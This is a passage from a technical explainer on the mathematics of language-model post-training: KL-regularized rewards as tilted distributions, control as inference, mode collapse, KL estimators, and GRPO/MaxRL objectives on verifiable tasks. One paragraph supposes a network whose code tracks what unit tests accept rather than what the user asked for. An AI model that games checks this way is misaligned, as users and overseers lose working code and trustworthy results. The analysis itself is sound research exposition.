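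The Olmo 3 version of the loss departs further from the derivation because it divides each log ratio by the length of the reply. Repeating the algebra with that division leaves a term log Z(x)·(β/|y⁺| − β/|y⁻|), which cancels only if the two replies have the same length. The Olmo 3 pairs also came from other models, whereas the standard recipe samples them from the reference model. Olmo 3's DPO stage is therefore related to a Bayesian update but is not one.

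### Chaining the stages

Now suppose that two stages of reward training both reach their optimum exactly. The first uses reward r1 and weight β1, with π0 as its reference, and produces

π1(y) ∝ π0(y)·exp(r1(y)/β1),

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1". The second uses r2 and β2, with π1 as its reference, and produces

π2(y) ∝ π1(y)·exp(r2(y)/β2) ∝ π0(y)·exp(r1(y)/β1 + r2(y)/β2).

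Addition does not depend on order, so swapping the stages gives the same model. The finished model exactly maximizes one function, E[r1/β1 + r2/β2] − KL(π||π0), and each further stage would add a term to the sum. This is a single objective in the second sense (optimality), and someone could write it down before training begins.

The combined objective need not be a single objective in the first sense, a function that every stage improves. If a second reward in the example gives 2 to reply A, perhaps because it is short, and 0 to B and C, and both β are 1, the combined objective is 1.70 for the reference model. The first stage moves probability from A to B and C, which lowers the combined objective to 1.32, and the second stage raises it to 1.79, its maximum.

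The result also depends on which model the second stage uses as its reference. A developer might measure the KL penalty from the original π0 again, perhaps to limit total drift. The optimum of the second stage is then proportional to π0·exp(r2/β2), which does not include r1.

| Model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model π0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After the first stage | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
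| After the second stage, KL from the first stage's output | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| After the second stage, KL from π0 again | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The second reward does not distinguish B from C. When the penalty refers to the first stage's output, the ratio of B to C stays at 1.1 to 1, as the first stage left it. When the penalty refers to π0, the ratio returns to the original 3 to 1, and the first stage has no effect on the optimum. Training would still start from the first stage's weights, so a real run that stopped early could keep some of that stage's effect, but further training would tend to remove it.

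A third arrangement keeps the reward fixed but repeatedly resets the reference to the current model during one stage. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) adopted such resets because, in long training runs, the KL term increasingly dominated the loss and the updates shrank. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives that if each round reaches its optimum, the model after k rounds is proportional to π0·exp(k·r/β). One round with a penalty of β/k gives the same result. Four rounds at β = 1 therefore turn the prior of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.002, 0.052 and 0.946, the distribution found above for β = 0.25. Although each round penalizes any departure from the model before it, the original prior has less influence after every round.

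Two procedures with the same posterior can produce different models. Huang, Jiang and colleagues constructed a case in which the base model gives the best reply at least one time in six. With a fixed reference, gradient training made that reply exponentially rare even as the average reward rose. Training then needed exponentially many steps to recover. This happened even with exact gradients, and at any penalty weight. Their version that resets the reference avoided the problem because it could use a strong penalty in each round.

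Ackermann and colleagues found a difference in practice as well. They trained a one-billion-weight model to summarize Reddit posts and used a separate reward model to stand in for true preferences. Five rounds at β = 0.3 should match a single round at β = 0.06, and the two did score similarly on the reward model used in training, but resets led to significantly higher scores on the separate one. Judged by that separate model, the summaries trained with resets had a win rate of 78.1% against reference summaries, compared with 62.2% for the best fixed penalty. A 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model showed no such gain (82.0% compared with 82.5%). Neither result could have been predicted from the target distribution alone, because the two procedures share it.

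In Olmo 3, only the DPO stage comes close to a tilt. SFT imitates demonstrations, and the RL stage has no KL term, so its objective doesn't have a tilted distribution as its unique optimum. For pipelines like this, the chained formula at most idealizes the later stages, with the SFT model as the prior.

### What counts as the evidence

Bayesian conditioning ordinarily starts from an observation, such as a blood test result. In the Bayesian reading of reward training, the counterpart to that observation comes from a framework called control as inference. Levine's *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) describes the framework for agents that act over many steps. It adds to each step a variable O, which equals 1 if the step is "optimal", and defines the probability that O = 1 as exp(r), where r is the step's reward. Conditioning on O = 1 at every step gives a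 posterior over actions, which is the agent's policy. Levine grants that the definition may at first seem "peculiar and arbitrary", and justifies it by the natural form of the resulting posterior.

Nobody observes O, and its probability has no definite value because the posterior depends only on differences in reward. In the three-reply example, rewards of −2, −1 and 0 make the replies "optimal" with probabilities 0.14, 0.37 and 1. Subtracting 1 from each reward lowers those probabilities to 0.05, 0.14 and 0.37 but leaves the posterior unchanged.

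The strength of the evidence is also a choice. Setting β = 0.25 raises exp(r) to the fourth power, which is the likelihood of four independent observations that O = 1, although no one has made any observations. Each reset of the reference also applies the same reward again, whereas updating repeatedly on the same data would be a mistake in statistics. Fan therefore calls exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood and the result a generalized Bayesian update. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the control-as-inference approach as "computation, not statistical inference".

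*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) makes a stronger criticism, that the framework ignores uncertainty about the rewards themselves. Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, illustrate this with a chain of states. At each state an agent can leave, or move on and receive a tiny negative reward. The last state either always gives +1 or always gives −1, and the two are equally likely at the outset. The expected reward is about zero whether the agent leaves or moves on, so exponentiating it makes the agent leave half the time at every state. With 20 states, the agent needs on the order of a million attempts to reach the end and learn which reward it gives. Acting on the actual probability that each action is optimal is just as slow. If the agent instead uses the probability that an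 action is optimal given that all its earlier actions were optimal, it needs only two attempts on average.

A reward model for text has the same gap. It returns one number for each reply, so a reply that resembles thousands of rated examples gets the same factor as an unfamiliar one with the same score. Training on human preferences does include ordinary statistical inference, but it happens earlier, when developers fit the reward model to raters' choices, which are real observations and provide evidence about r. To turn r into a distribution over replies, developers must also decide how much reward justifies how large a departure from π0, and β expresses that decision.

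Conditioning on success can also favor actions that succeed by luck. This problem arises for an agent that uses a search engine or negotiates with other people, but not for a single written reply, where the model's choice of tokens is the only source of randomness. Suppose that one action always gives a reward of 1, and another gives 4 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The reference model chooses each half the time, and β = 1. The risky action has the lower average reward, 0.4, but its average exp(r) is 6.4, compared with 2.7 for the safe action. Exact conditioning on O = 1 therefore selects the risky action 70% of the time. The KL-regularized RL objective uses the average reward of each action and selects the risky one only 35% of the time. Levine recommends the RL result, which he obtains by a variational approximation that lets the agent's actions change but holds the environment's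 probabilities fixed. In such settings, the optimum of training differs from the exact posterior and is the better policy for most purposes.

In some cases, though, the evidence is a fact about the text. A program either passes its unit tests or fails them, and conditioning on a pass gives the filtered model, which describes what the reference model writes when it succeeds. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) reports another case. It compares several methods of pretraining with human feedback, and the best was a simple one that trains the model to imitate web text conditioned on a score for each text, such as how offensive it is. Because the score is part of the data, the trained model can be prompted for text with a good score in the same way as for text on a given subject. A preference reward with an adjustable β has no corresponding event, and its posterior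 reflects a trade-off that the developers set.

This affects the chained formula too. Multiplying the likelihoods of two observations is correct when they are independent given the reply. If two reward models have both learned the same preference among raters for long answers, the sum r1/β1 + r2/β2 counts that preference twice. The final model is still optimal for the sum, but it favours length more than either group of raters did.

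## Where the conditioning account fails in practice

The tilted distribution is the exact optimum of reward training with a KL penalty, but trained models often give less varied answers than one would expect from "updating a prior." Either the tilted distribution is itself narrow, or training does not reach it. In the optimality sense, a single objective describes the model only in the first case, where the model is optimal for the function its developers wrote down.

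### Targets that concentrate on one answer

The constant Z cancels when one compares two replies under the tilted distribution, which leaves

log[π*(y1)/π*(y2)] = log[π0(y1)/π0(y2)] + [r(y1) − r(y2)]/β.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this ratio to work out the shape of the target. Suppose two replies are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1. With β = 1, the higher-reward reply is about 1.1 times as likely as the other under the target. With β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, it is e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7×10⁴³, times as likely. A reward model rarely gives two good replies the same score, so at this β nearly all the probability goes to the one with the highest score.

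The weight β determines how much extra reward is needed to offset a lower prior probability. In one simulation, a reply with reward 0.75 was 6.7 times as likely under the reference model as a reply with reward 1. The formula predicts that the target makes the higher-reward reply more likely only when β is below 0.132, and the trained policies did switch to that reply between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

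Automatic checkers usually give every correct answer the same reward. The last term of the formula is then zero, so the target keeps the reference model's ratio between any two correct answers, whatever the value of β. If the reference model uses one valid method 100 times as often as another, so does the target. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that equal rewards also tend to produce a target with a single dominant answer. That follows only if the reference model already strongly favours one correct answer. In the earlier example it does not, because it gives the two correct methods, A and B, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3.

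Some developers penalize the forward divergence KL(π0||π) instead, hoping to keep more variety. The target then becomes β·π0(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the three replies with prior probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2, the forward penalty with β = 1 gives 0.27, 0.25 and 0.48, compared with 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34 for the exponential tilt. The forward penalty puts more weight on the highest-scoring reply. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026, the later conference version) reports that low β and equal rewards tend to concentrate the target under either penalty.

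Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward. Developers choose a threshold for a good reply and take as an anchor z the good reply that the reference model finds most likely. Every good reply y then receives the reward

r(z) + β·log[π0(z)/π0(y)].

The added term cancels the prior, so all good replies have the same probability in the target. In the example with A, B and C, the anchor is A. With β = 0.1, the reward for B rises from 1 to 1.05, and the target gives A and B almost exactly 0.5 each. MARA still uses a tilted distribution, but the Bayesian reading only partly applies, because the prior no longer influences the choice among good replies.

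GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA by training a 3-billion-weight Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, with equal reward for both. Without MARA, all but one of the runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the base model preferred. With MARA, many runs produced the two about equally often. Some of the runs without MARA apparently settled on 2, although the target for equal rewards never reverses the base model's preference. So a narrow target cannot fully explain the collapse, even in this experiment.

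A 1.7-billion-parameter model was also trained on chat prompts and scored with a second reward model not used in training. RLOO, like GRPO, is a standard RL algorithm that compares several replies to the same prompt.

| Model | Reward used in training | Second reward model | Distinct kinds of answer | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
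| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard error for distinct kinds of answer is about 0.25, so only the forward version shows a notable gain on that measure, and semantic diversity did not recover at all. In two drug-design tasks, MARA raised the number of different high-scoring molecules found from 6,569 to 6,834 and from 5,433 to 5,635. These gains are much smaller than those in the two-number task. A better target restores some, but not all, of the variety that training removes.

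### Targets that the network cannot reach

With rewards of 0 and 1, the tilted distribution has a simple form. Let a be the probability that the reference model answers a prompt correctly. The target's success rate is then

μ = a·exp(1/β) / [1 − a + a·exp(1/β)].

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the target accuracy set by β depends heavily on *a*, the reference model's success rate. A target that is right 90% of the time requires β = 0.23 if the reference model succeeds on 10% of attempts, and β = 0.45 if it succeeds on half. A developer who fixes one β for a whole data set therefore sets different target accuracies for prompts with different success rates.

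As β falls towards zero, the tilted distribution approaches the filtered model (the reference model conditioned on a correct answer). Dymetman proves that the forward divergence from the filtered model to the tilted distribution shrinks to zero. For a = 0.5 and β = 0.2, it is 0.007. But the reverse divergence is infinite at every β, because the tilted distribution gives wrong answers some probability and the filtered model gives them none. The reverse divergence is also infinite for any language model whose output layer gives every token a positive probability. Developers therefore cannot use the filtered model directly as the target of a reverse KL and can only approach it by lowering β.

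The tilted distribution that training targets cannot explain every loss of coverage. Whenever the reference model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails on a prompt, the tilted distribution's success rate μ is higher than the reference model's rate a, so the tilted distribution is more likely to solve the prompt in any given number of attempts. Dymetman cites reports of trained models that fall behind their base model when both get many attempts. Those models must have failed to match the tilted distribution on at least some prompts.

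An example with five outputs shows how a model can fail to match the filtered model. The reference model gives the outputs probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are correct. The filtered model therefore gives them probabilities of 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0 and 0. Dymetman compares two candidates by their total variation distance from the filtered model, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

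| Candidate | Probabilities | Success rate | Distance from filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close copy with some errors | 0.19, 0.41, 0.33, 0.03, 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Concentrated on one output | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.54 |

The concentrated candidate has a KL divergence from the reference model of 1.22, compared with 0.44 for the close copy, and its success rate is 0.05 higher. It therefore scores higher on the penalized objective when β is below 0.05/0.78, or about 0.064. The tilted distribution would score higher than both, but if the network can represent only these two candidates, β determines which one is optimal.

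Dymetman then trained a model that could not represent its target. The outputs were three-token sequences from a three-token vocabulary, and a sequence was correct if its first and last tokens matched. The reference model could use both earlier tokens when choosing the last one. The trained model was a bigram model, which uses only the previous token, so it could not use the first token when choosing the last. It could still get every sequence right, for example by always repeating one token. The experiment enumerated all 27 sequences, so there was no sampling error.

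In one run with β = 0.2, the trained model put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. With β = 0.1, it put 97% on one of them, although nine sequences were correct. Across eight randomly generated reference models, training with β = 0.02 gave a mean success rate of 0.996 and a mean distance from the filtered model of 0.70. The best bigram models that Dymetman could find had a mean distance from the filtered model of 0.36, so the architecture accounts for only about half of the gap.

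However, the bigram model that matched the filtered model most closely, with the lowest forward divergence from it, succeeded only 43% of the time. With this architecture, no setting provides both a close match and a high success rate. A developer who needs one correct answer would reasonably choose the collapsed model, whereas someone who wants to sample many different solutions might not.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to large language models. They are far more flexible than a bigram model, but a simple check on a complete text can still define a filtered model that no network generating token by token can match. Dymetman presents the drift towards a few outputs as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem. He also found that a model able to represent the filtered model exactly still collapsed at small β, because the steep gain in success rate early in training drew it towards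 a single output. Starting from a model trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. A model can therefore miss the target because of the path training takes, as well as because of limited capacity.

One way to avoid the infinite divergence is to minimize the forward KL to the filtered model, which penalizes a model for neglecting correct answers. Fine-tuning a model on its own replies that passed the check already approximates this. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that research on RL with automatic checkers has largely overlooked such alternatives to the reverse KL. These alternatives require samples from the filtered model, which are scarce when the reference model rarely succeeds.

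### Updates that do not follow the stated objective

Even a suitable target helps only if the training updates lead towards it. Developers cannot compute the KL penalty exactly, so they estimate it from the replies that the model samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, study two common estimators. With ρ = π0/π for a sampled token, they are

K1 = −log ρ and K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ.

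Suppose the reference model gives replies A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and the current model gives A 0.8 and B 0.2. K1 is 0.47 for A and −0.92 for B, and K3 is 0.10 for A and 0.58 for B. Both average 0.193 over the current model's samples, which is the true divergence. K3 is never negative and usually varies less, so many developers prefer it.

An estimator with the right average can still have the wrong gradient. The divergence depends on both the log ratio of each reply and how often the model samples that reply. If developers subtract the estimate from the reward, the update treats it as a fixed score and captures only the effect of changes in sampling frequency. If they add it to the loss, automatic differentiation captures only the effect of changes in the log ratio. The table gives the average gradient with respect to A's logit, the raw score that the network converts into A's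 probability. A positive number means that the update moves the model back towards the reference.

| Estimator and place | Average gradient in the example | Result of training in Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.222 (the exact value) | Stable, with the best accuracy |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| K3 in the loss | 0.300 | Stable, with lower accuracy |
| K3 in the reward | −0.078 | Partial or complete collapse |

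K1 in the loss only adds noise, because its gradient averages to zero. Using K3 in the reward moves the model in the wrong direction. The penalty is larger for B, the reply that the model now produces too rarely, so the update makes B even rarer and widens the gap that the penalty should close.

GRPO popularized using K3 in the loss. This term's average gradient is that of a forward KL at each token, so in the one-token case its optimum is the forward-penalty target that GX-Chen and colleagues describe, not the exponential tilt. If a paper states the reverse-KL objective but its code follows a different update, the Bayesian formula describes the stated objective but not the trained model. Shah and colleagues also warn that biased updates may not be the gradient of any function. In that case, even this one stage of training does not optimize a fixed objective.

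The results in the table come from a 7-billion-weight Qwen model and an 8-billion-weight Llama model, both trained on competition mathematics. Putting K3 in the reward led to some degree of collapse at all four values of β, from 0.05 to 1. At β = 0.05, putting K1 in the reward worked better than putting K3 in the loss. The average relative gains were 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. Adding either estimator to both the reward and the loss would recover the correct gradient, provided the replies come from the current model.

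Large training runs often break that condition because the machines that generate replies lag behind the ones that update the weights. None of the four arrangements then gives an unbiased gradient. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss still kept these delayed runs stable, while runs without a penalty became unstable. A penalty can therefore help stabilize training even when it no longer defines the objective in the formula.

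### Training without the penalty

Some recipes have no KL term to estimate. InstructGPT subtracted the KL penalty from the reward, and GRPO, which DeepSeek used for R1, put it in the loss. Two well-known successors to GRPO from 2025, DAPO and Dr. GRPO, dropped it, and Olmo 3 also left it out. According to Dymetman, the argument for removing the penalty is that it restricts a model too much when the model has to learn long chains of reasoning. Others still use it. *Scaling Up RL* kept the penalty and reset its reference model, and Shah and colleagues put it back into Dr. GRPO for their delayed runs. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, used it in all their main language-model comparisons but noted that others often do not.

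Without the penalty, the objective contains no prior. In the example with A, B and C, a model scores 1 if it always answers A, always answers B or mixes the two in any proportion. The filtered model scores no higher than any of the infinitely many other optima. Which optimum a model approaches depends on where training starts, how each update works and when the developers stop training.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this process for a policy with one adjustable logit per outcome. If p is an outcome's probability and A its advantage (its reward minus the current average), gradient ascent changes the log ratio of outcomes i and j at the rate

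p_i·A_i − p_j·A_j.

Two correct answers have the same advantage, but the more common one gets the larger update. If a model starts with probability 0.5 on correct answer A, 0.3 on correct answer B and 0.2 on wrong answer C, then under these equations A is at about 0.78 and B at 0.21 by the time C has fallen to 0.01. The ratio of A to B rises from 1.7 to 3.7, while conditioning on a correct answer would have kept it at 1.7.

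Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable and say that a KL term merely opposes it. That claim is too strong when the policy can represent its target, because a positive KL weight gives the objective a unique optimum that keeps the ratio. Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested such a case with 100 possible actions, where two separate groups of actions earned a reward. GRPO kept both groups at every positive KL weight they tried. The analysis by Sinha and colleagues applies better to recipes without the KL term. Their remedy divides each reward by how often its outcome appears among the sampled replies, which removes the advantage of being common. On a grid with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO settled on one, while the modified version covered all four.

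A model can drift among correct answers without moving far from its starting point. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using GRPO with a 0/1 reward and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared them with SFT models that had learned the new task equally well. The RL models' scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed, while the SFT models' scores fell, most sharply after training on mathematics. A robot-control model showed the same contrast.

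Across these runs, divergence from the base model on the new task predicted forgetting better than the size or sparsity of the weight changes did. A quadratic function of this divergence explained 96% of the variance in forgetting in the small digit-labelling network and 71% in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that a model training on its own samples can only reinforce replies it already produces with some frequency, so among the many policies that solve a task, it tends to find one close to the one it started with. They call this explanation RL's Razor.

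In the example, KL(π||π0) is 0.24 after the drift that Sinha and colleagues' equations predict. The closest policy with the same success rate has a divergence of 0.18, and SFT on demonstrations that all use method B would approach 1.20. RL ends much nearer to the base model than this SFT run does, but not at the minimum. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL does reach the closest solution in a simplified setting, so the exact end point depends on the assumptions. Their digit experiment, described earlier, suggests that RL can fail to reach that solution.

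*Retaining by Doing* likewise attributes low forgetting to training on the model's own samples, not to the KL penalty. SFT also caused much less forgetting when the model regenerated the replies at every pass through the data, but replies generated only by the initial model were not enough. Sampling from the current model does not guarantee a small change, however. In self-distillation, a model learns to match the predictions it makes when its prompt also includes extra information, such as a correct solution. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) proves that one such method generally moves further from the base model than its success rate requires, even though it trains on the model's own samples. The reward signal also matters, because a 0/1 check treats all correct replies alike, whereas a model's own token predictions favour some over others.

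Short training provides further protection. Nicolicioiu and colleagues consider the penalized objective a reasonable model even of runs without a penalty, because developers start from the base policy and rarely train to convergence. This assumes that developers stop early, whereas a penalty would still offer protection if they continued the run.

### Measuring the gap

The formula for the tilted distribution also provides a way to check how well it describes a trained model. For any policy, the shortfall from the maximum of the penalized objective equals β·KL(π||π*). With 0/1 rewards, an identity that Dymetman proves makes it possible to measure the gap even if the developers never chose a β. Let a be the base model's success rate on a prompt, μ the trained model's, and π_μ the tilted distribution that has the same success rate μ. Then

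KL(π||π_μ) = KL(π||π0) − [μ·log(μ/a) + (1 − μ)·log((1 − μ)/(1 − a))].

The bracketed term is the smallest divergence from the base model that any policy needs to succeed at rate μ. The remainder is divergence that the reward did not require. All three quantities on the right can be estimated from samples. Two are success rates, and the third is KL(π||π0), which is estimated by averaging K1 over the trained model's complete replies.

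In the example after the drift, a is 0.80 and μ is 0.99, so the bracket is 0.18. The measured divergence is 0.24, which leaves a gap of 0.06. The tilted distribution with β = 0.31 has the same success rate but would give A a probability of 0.62 and B 0.37, compared with the trained model's 0.78 and 0.21. Conditioning on success correctly predicts the error rate and that A remains more common, but it overstates how often the model uses B. If the model had collapsed onto A completely, the gap would be 0.47, and the conditioning account would predict B in more than a third of replies even though the model would never use it.

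A small gap on the training prompts is weak evidence of a small gap on other prompts. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a bound on how much performance a model can lose on an earlier task. The bound depends on the divergence measured on text that the old model writes for the old task's prompts. A penalty computed on new prompts can prevent forgetting only if the new data are close enough to the old. Shenfeld and colleagues found a correlation that suggests the two divergences often rise and fall together, but a developer who trains a model on mathematics still has to measure the divergence on medical questions to know how much the model has changed on them.

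## Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks

Many recipes for mathematics and code have no KL penalty, so they have no tilted distribution as a target. They usually use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a reply earns a reward of 1 if it passes an automatic check and 0 if it fails. With this reward, one can work out which function a training step increases, so the stage has a precise objective, although many very different models maximize it.

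### One training step

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, reduce the popular algorithms to one procedure. Pick a prompt x, sample M answers from the current model, check them, give each answer a coefficient Z, and update the model's weights θ:

θ ← θ + η·(1/M)·Σ Z_i·∇log π(y_i|x).

Here η is the learning rate, and ∇log π(y_i|x) is the direction in which the log-probability of answer y_i rises fastest. The update makes answers with positive coefficients more likely and those with negative coefficients less likely. If every coefficient were 1 and the answers came from a data set, this would be the SFT update.

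The algorithms differ in how they choose Z. REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, uses the reward R_i itself. A common variant subtracts the group's average reward R̄. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

Z_i = (R_i − R̄) / (√(R̄·(1 − R̄)) + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Rejection sampling averages the gradients of the correct answers and ignores the rest. Suppose that two of eight answers are correct. The average reward is then 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433.

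| Algorithm | Z for each correct answer | Z for each incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | 0 |
| REINFORCE minus the average | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| Rejection sampling | 4 | 0 |

Subtracting the average reduces noise without changing the expected direction of the update, because the gradients ∇log π average to zero over the model's own samples. If all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, every GRPO coefficient is zero and the prompt has no effect on the update.

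### The function each algorithm climbs

Let p be the probability that the model answers a prompt correctly, which is the sum of π(y|x) over all correct answers. Since ∇π equals π·∇log π,

∇p = Σ π(y|x)·∇log π(y|x), summed over correct answers.

The right-hand side is also the average REINFORCE update, so REINFORCE does stochastic gradient ascent on p. Davis and Recht show that the other rules do the same for different increasing functions h(p), averaged over the prompts. h(p) is close to log p for rejection sampling and to 2·arcsin√p for GRPO. Both approximations improve as the number of samples grows.

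By the chain rule, ∇h(p) = h′(p)·∇p. On a single prompt, the algorithms' average updates therefore all point in the same direction and differ only in the factor h′(p).

| Success probability p | REINFORCE | GRPO, many samples | Exact log p | Rejection sampling, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 100 | 7.7 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 3.3 | 10 | 5.7 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
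| 0.99 | 1 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

GRPO gives as much extra weight to very easy prompts as to very hard ones. Rejection sampling with eight samples per prompt gives the hardest prompts much less weight than maximizing log p would, because most groups of eight contain no correct answer to learn from.

These factors multiply ∇p, which is itself small when p is near 0 or 1. If a prompt's success depends on a single adjustable logit, ∇p equals p(1 − p). REINFORCE then moves the logit about 25 times as fast for a prompt with a 50% success rate as for one with a 1% success rate. The ratio is about five for GRPO and about one half for exact optimization of log p.

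The choice of h also affects which of two imperfect models counts as better. Suppose one model solves each of two prompts half the time, and a second model solves one prompt 90% of the time and the other 20%. The second model has the higher average p (0.55 against 0.50), but the first has the higher average log p (−0.69 against −0.86). Describing a partly trained model as close to optimal for "getting answers right" is therefore ambiguous unless h is specified.

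If the network can answer every prompt correctly every time, all the algorithms have the same maximum, because every increasing function h(p) is largest at p = 1. Davis and Recht compare choosing between the algorithms to choosing between two standard losses for classification, and see no reason to prefer any h over p itself.

### What the optimum leaves open

The condition p = 1 fixes only the total probability of the correct answers. As the earlier example with A, B and C showed, any way of dividing that probability among them is optimal. If both are correct, a short algebraic solution earns the same reward as a rambling one that tries five methods first, so the reward does not favor either style of reasoning.

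Davis and Recht's argument also applies to motives, which they do not discuss. The value of p depends only on how likely each reply is, not on the computation that produces it. Suppose two networks write identical programs for every training prompt, but one network's computation tracks what the user asked for and the other's tracks what the tests will accept. Both networks have the same p. The reward could separate them only if training included prompts where the two computations lead to different programs.

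The starting model and the path of training determine which of the optima the model reaches. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) varied the starting model and kept the reward the same. They invented an arithmetic in which arbitrary symbols stand for the numbers 0 to 10. In some problems, the model had to find the result of a series of operations, and in others it had to find the starting value from the result. They used SFT to teach copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason forwards, to reason backwards, or to do either at random. All three versions reached about 80% accuracy.

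They then trained every version with GRPO on longer problems. The forward-only models levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only models at about 50%, while the mixed models reached at least 95%. The mixed models had learned to use the strategy that suited each type of problem. No model developed a strategy that was missing from its SFT data.

The path matters because a correct answer that is already common tends to receive larger updates, as the earlier analysis of training without a penalty showed. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) followed Qwen and Phi models through long training runs with five recipes, including GRPO with a KL penalty. The models came to rely on one strategy, and their accuracy later dropped abruptly. The paper proves that a fixed KL penalty cannot prevent this when one strategy's reward advantage is large relative to β. The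 proof does not cover strategies with exactly equal rewards, which keep their starting ratio at the penalized optimum. Prompting the model with different solution methods during training and adding a term to balance those methods improved accuracy by up to 13.4 percentage points over the baselines.

### Learning from successes

Dividing ∇p by p gives the gradient of log p:

∇log p = Σ [π(y|x)/p]·∇log π(y|x), summed over correct answers.

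The ratio π(y|x)/p is the probability of an answer given that it is correct. The gradient of log p is therefore the average gradient over successful samples. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) proves this identity and builds a training method, MaxRL, on it. In the group of eight, MaxRL divides the sum of the two correct answers' gradients by two, whereas REINFORCE divides it by eight. In practice, MaxRL also subtracts a baseline to reduce noise.

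The name refers to maximum likelihood, the principle behind next-token training. Here log p is the log-likelihood of a correct final answer, summed over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it. It can be expanded as

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …].

The quantity (1 − p)^k is the probability that k independent samples all fail. One minus that quantity is called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. Hence

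∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½·∇pass@2 + ⅓·∇pass@3 + ….

REINFORCE keeps only the first term. MaxRL averages over the successes in a group of N samples, which in expectation gives exactly the first N terms. Drawing more samples therefore only reduces noise in REINFORCE, but in MaxRL it also changes the objective.

Tajwar and colleagues compared MaxRL with GRPO by training Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 math prompts. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four main benchmarks. It improved pass@k over the base model in seven of eight settings, while GRPO lowered pass@k at large k. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO. So algorithms that share an ideal optimum can produce noticeably different models in runs of ordinary length, which is a practical reason to care about h.

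MaxRL moves the model a small step towards imitating its own successes and then samples again. In success conditioning, a developer instead collects many successes and fine-tunes on them until the model matches the filtered model. From the same starting model, the expected first step of this fine-tuning is the same as the first step of training on exact log p.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that the full procedure solves a definite optimization problem. It achieves the largest first-order gain in success that is possible within a limit on the χ² divergence from the starting model,

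χ²(π||π0) = Σ π0(y)·[π(y)/π0(y) − 1]².

The data determine the limit, so the developer has no constant like β to set. The earlier model gives correct answers A and B probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and wrong answer C a probability of 0.2. Conditioning on success changes these to 0.625, 0.375 and 0, a χ² divergence of 0.8·0.25² + 0.2·1² = 0.25. The success rate rises from 0.8 to 1, which is also a relative gain of 0.25. Russo proves that this kind of equality holds at every decision the model makes, and that exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate.

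### The dispute over pass@k

Training can make a model more likely to solve a problem on a single attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts, when both rates are averaged over a set of problems. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training raises one rate to 90% and lowers the other to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 0.10 to 0.45, while average pass@64 falls from 0.999 to 0.5. Researchers disagree about whether RL on verifiable tasks does more than shift success between problems in this way.

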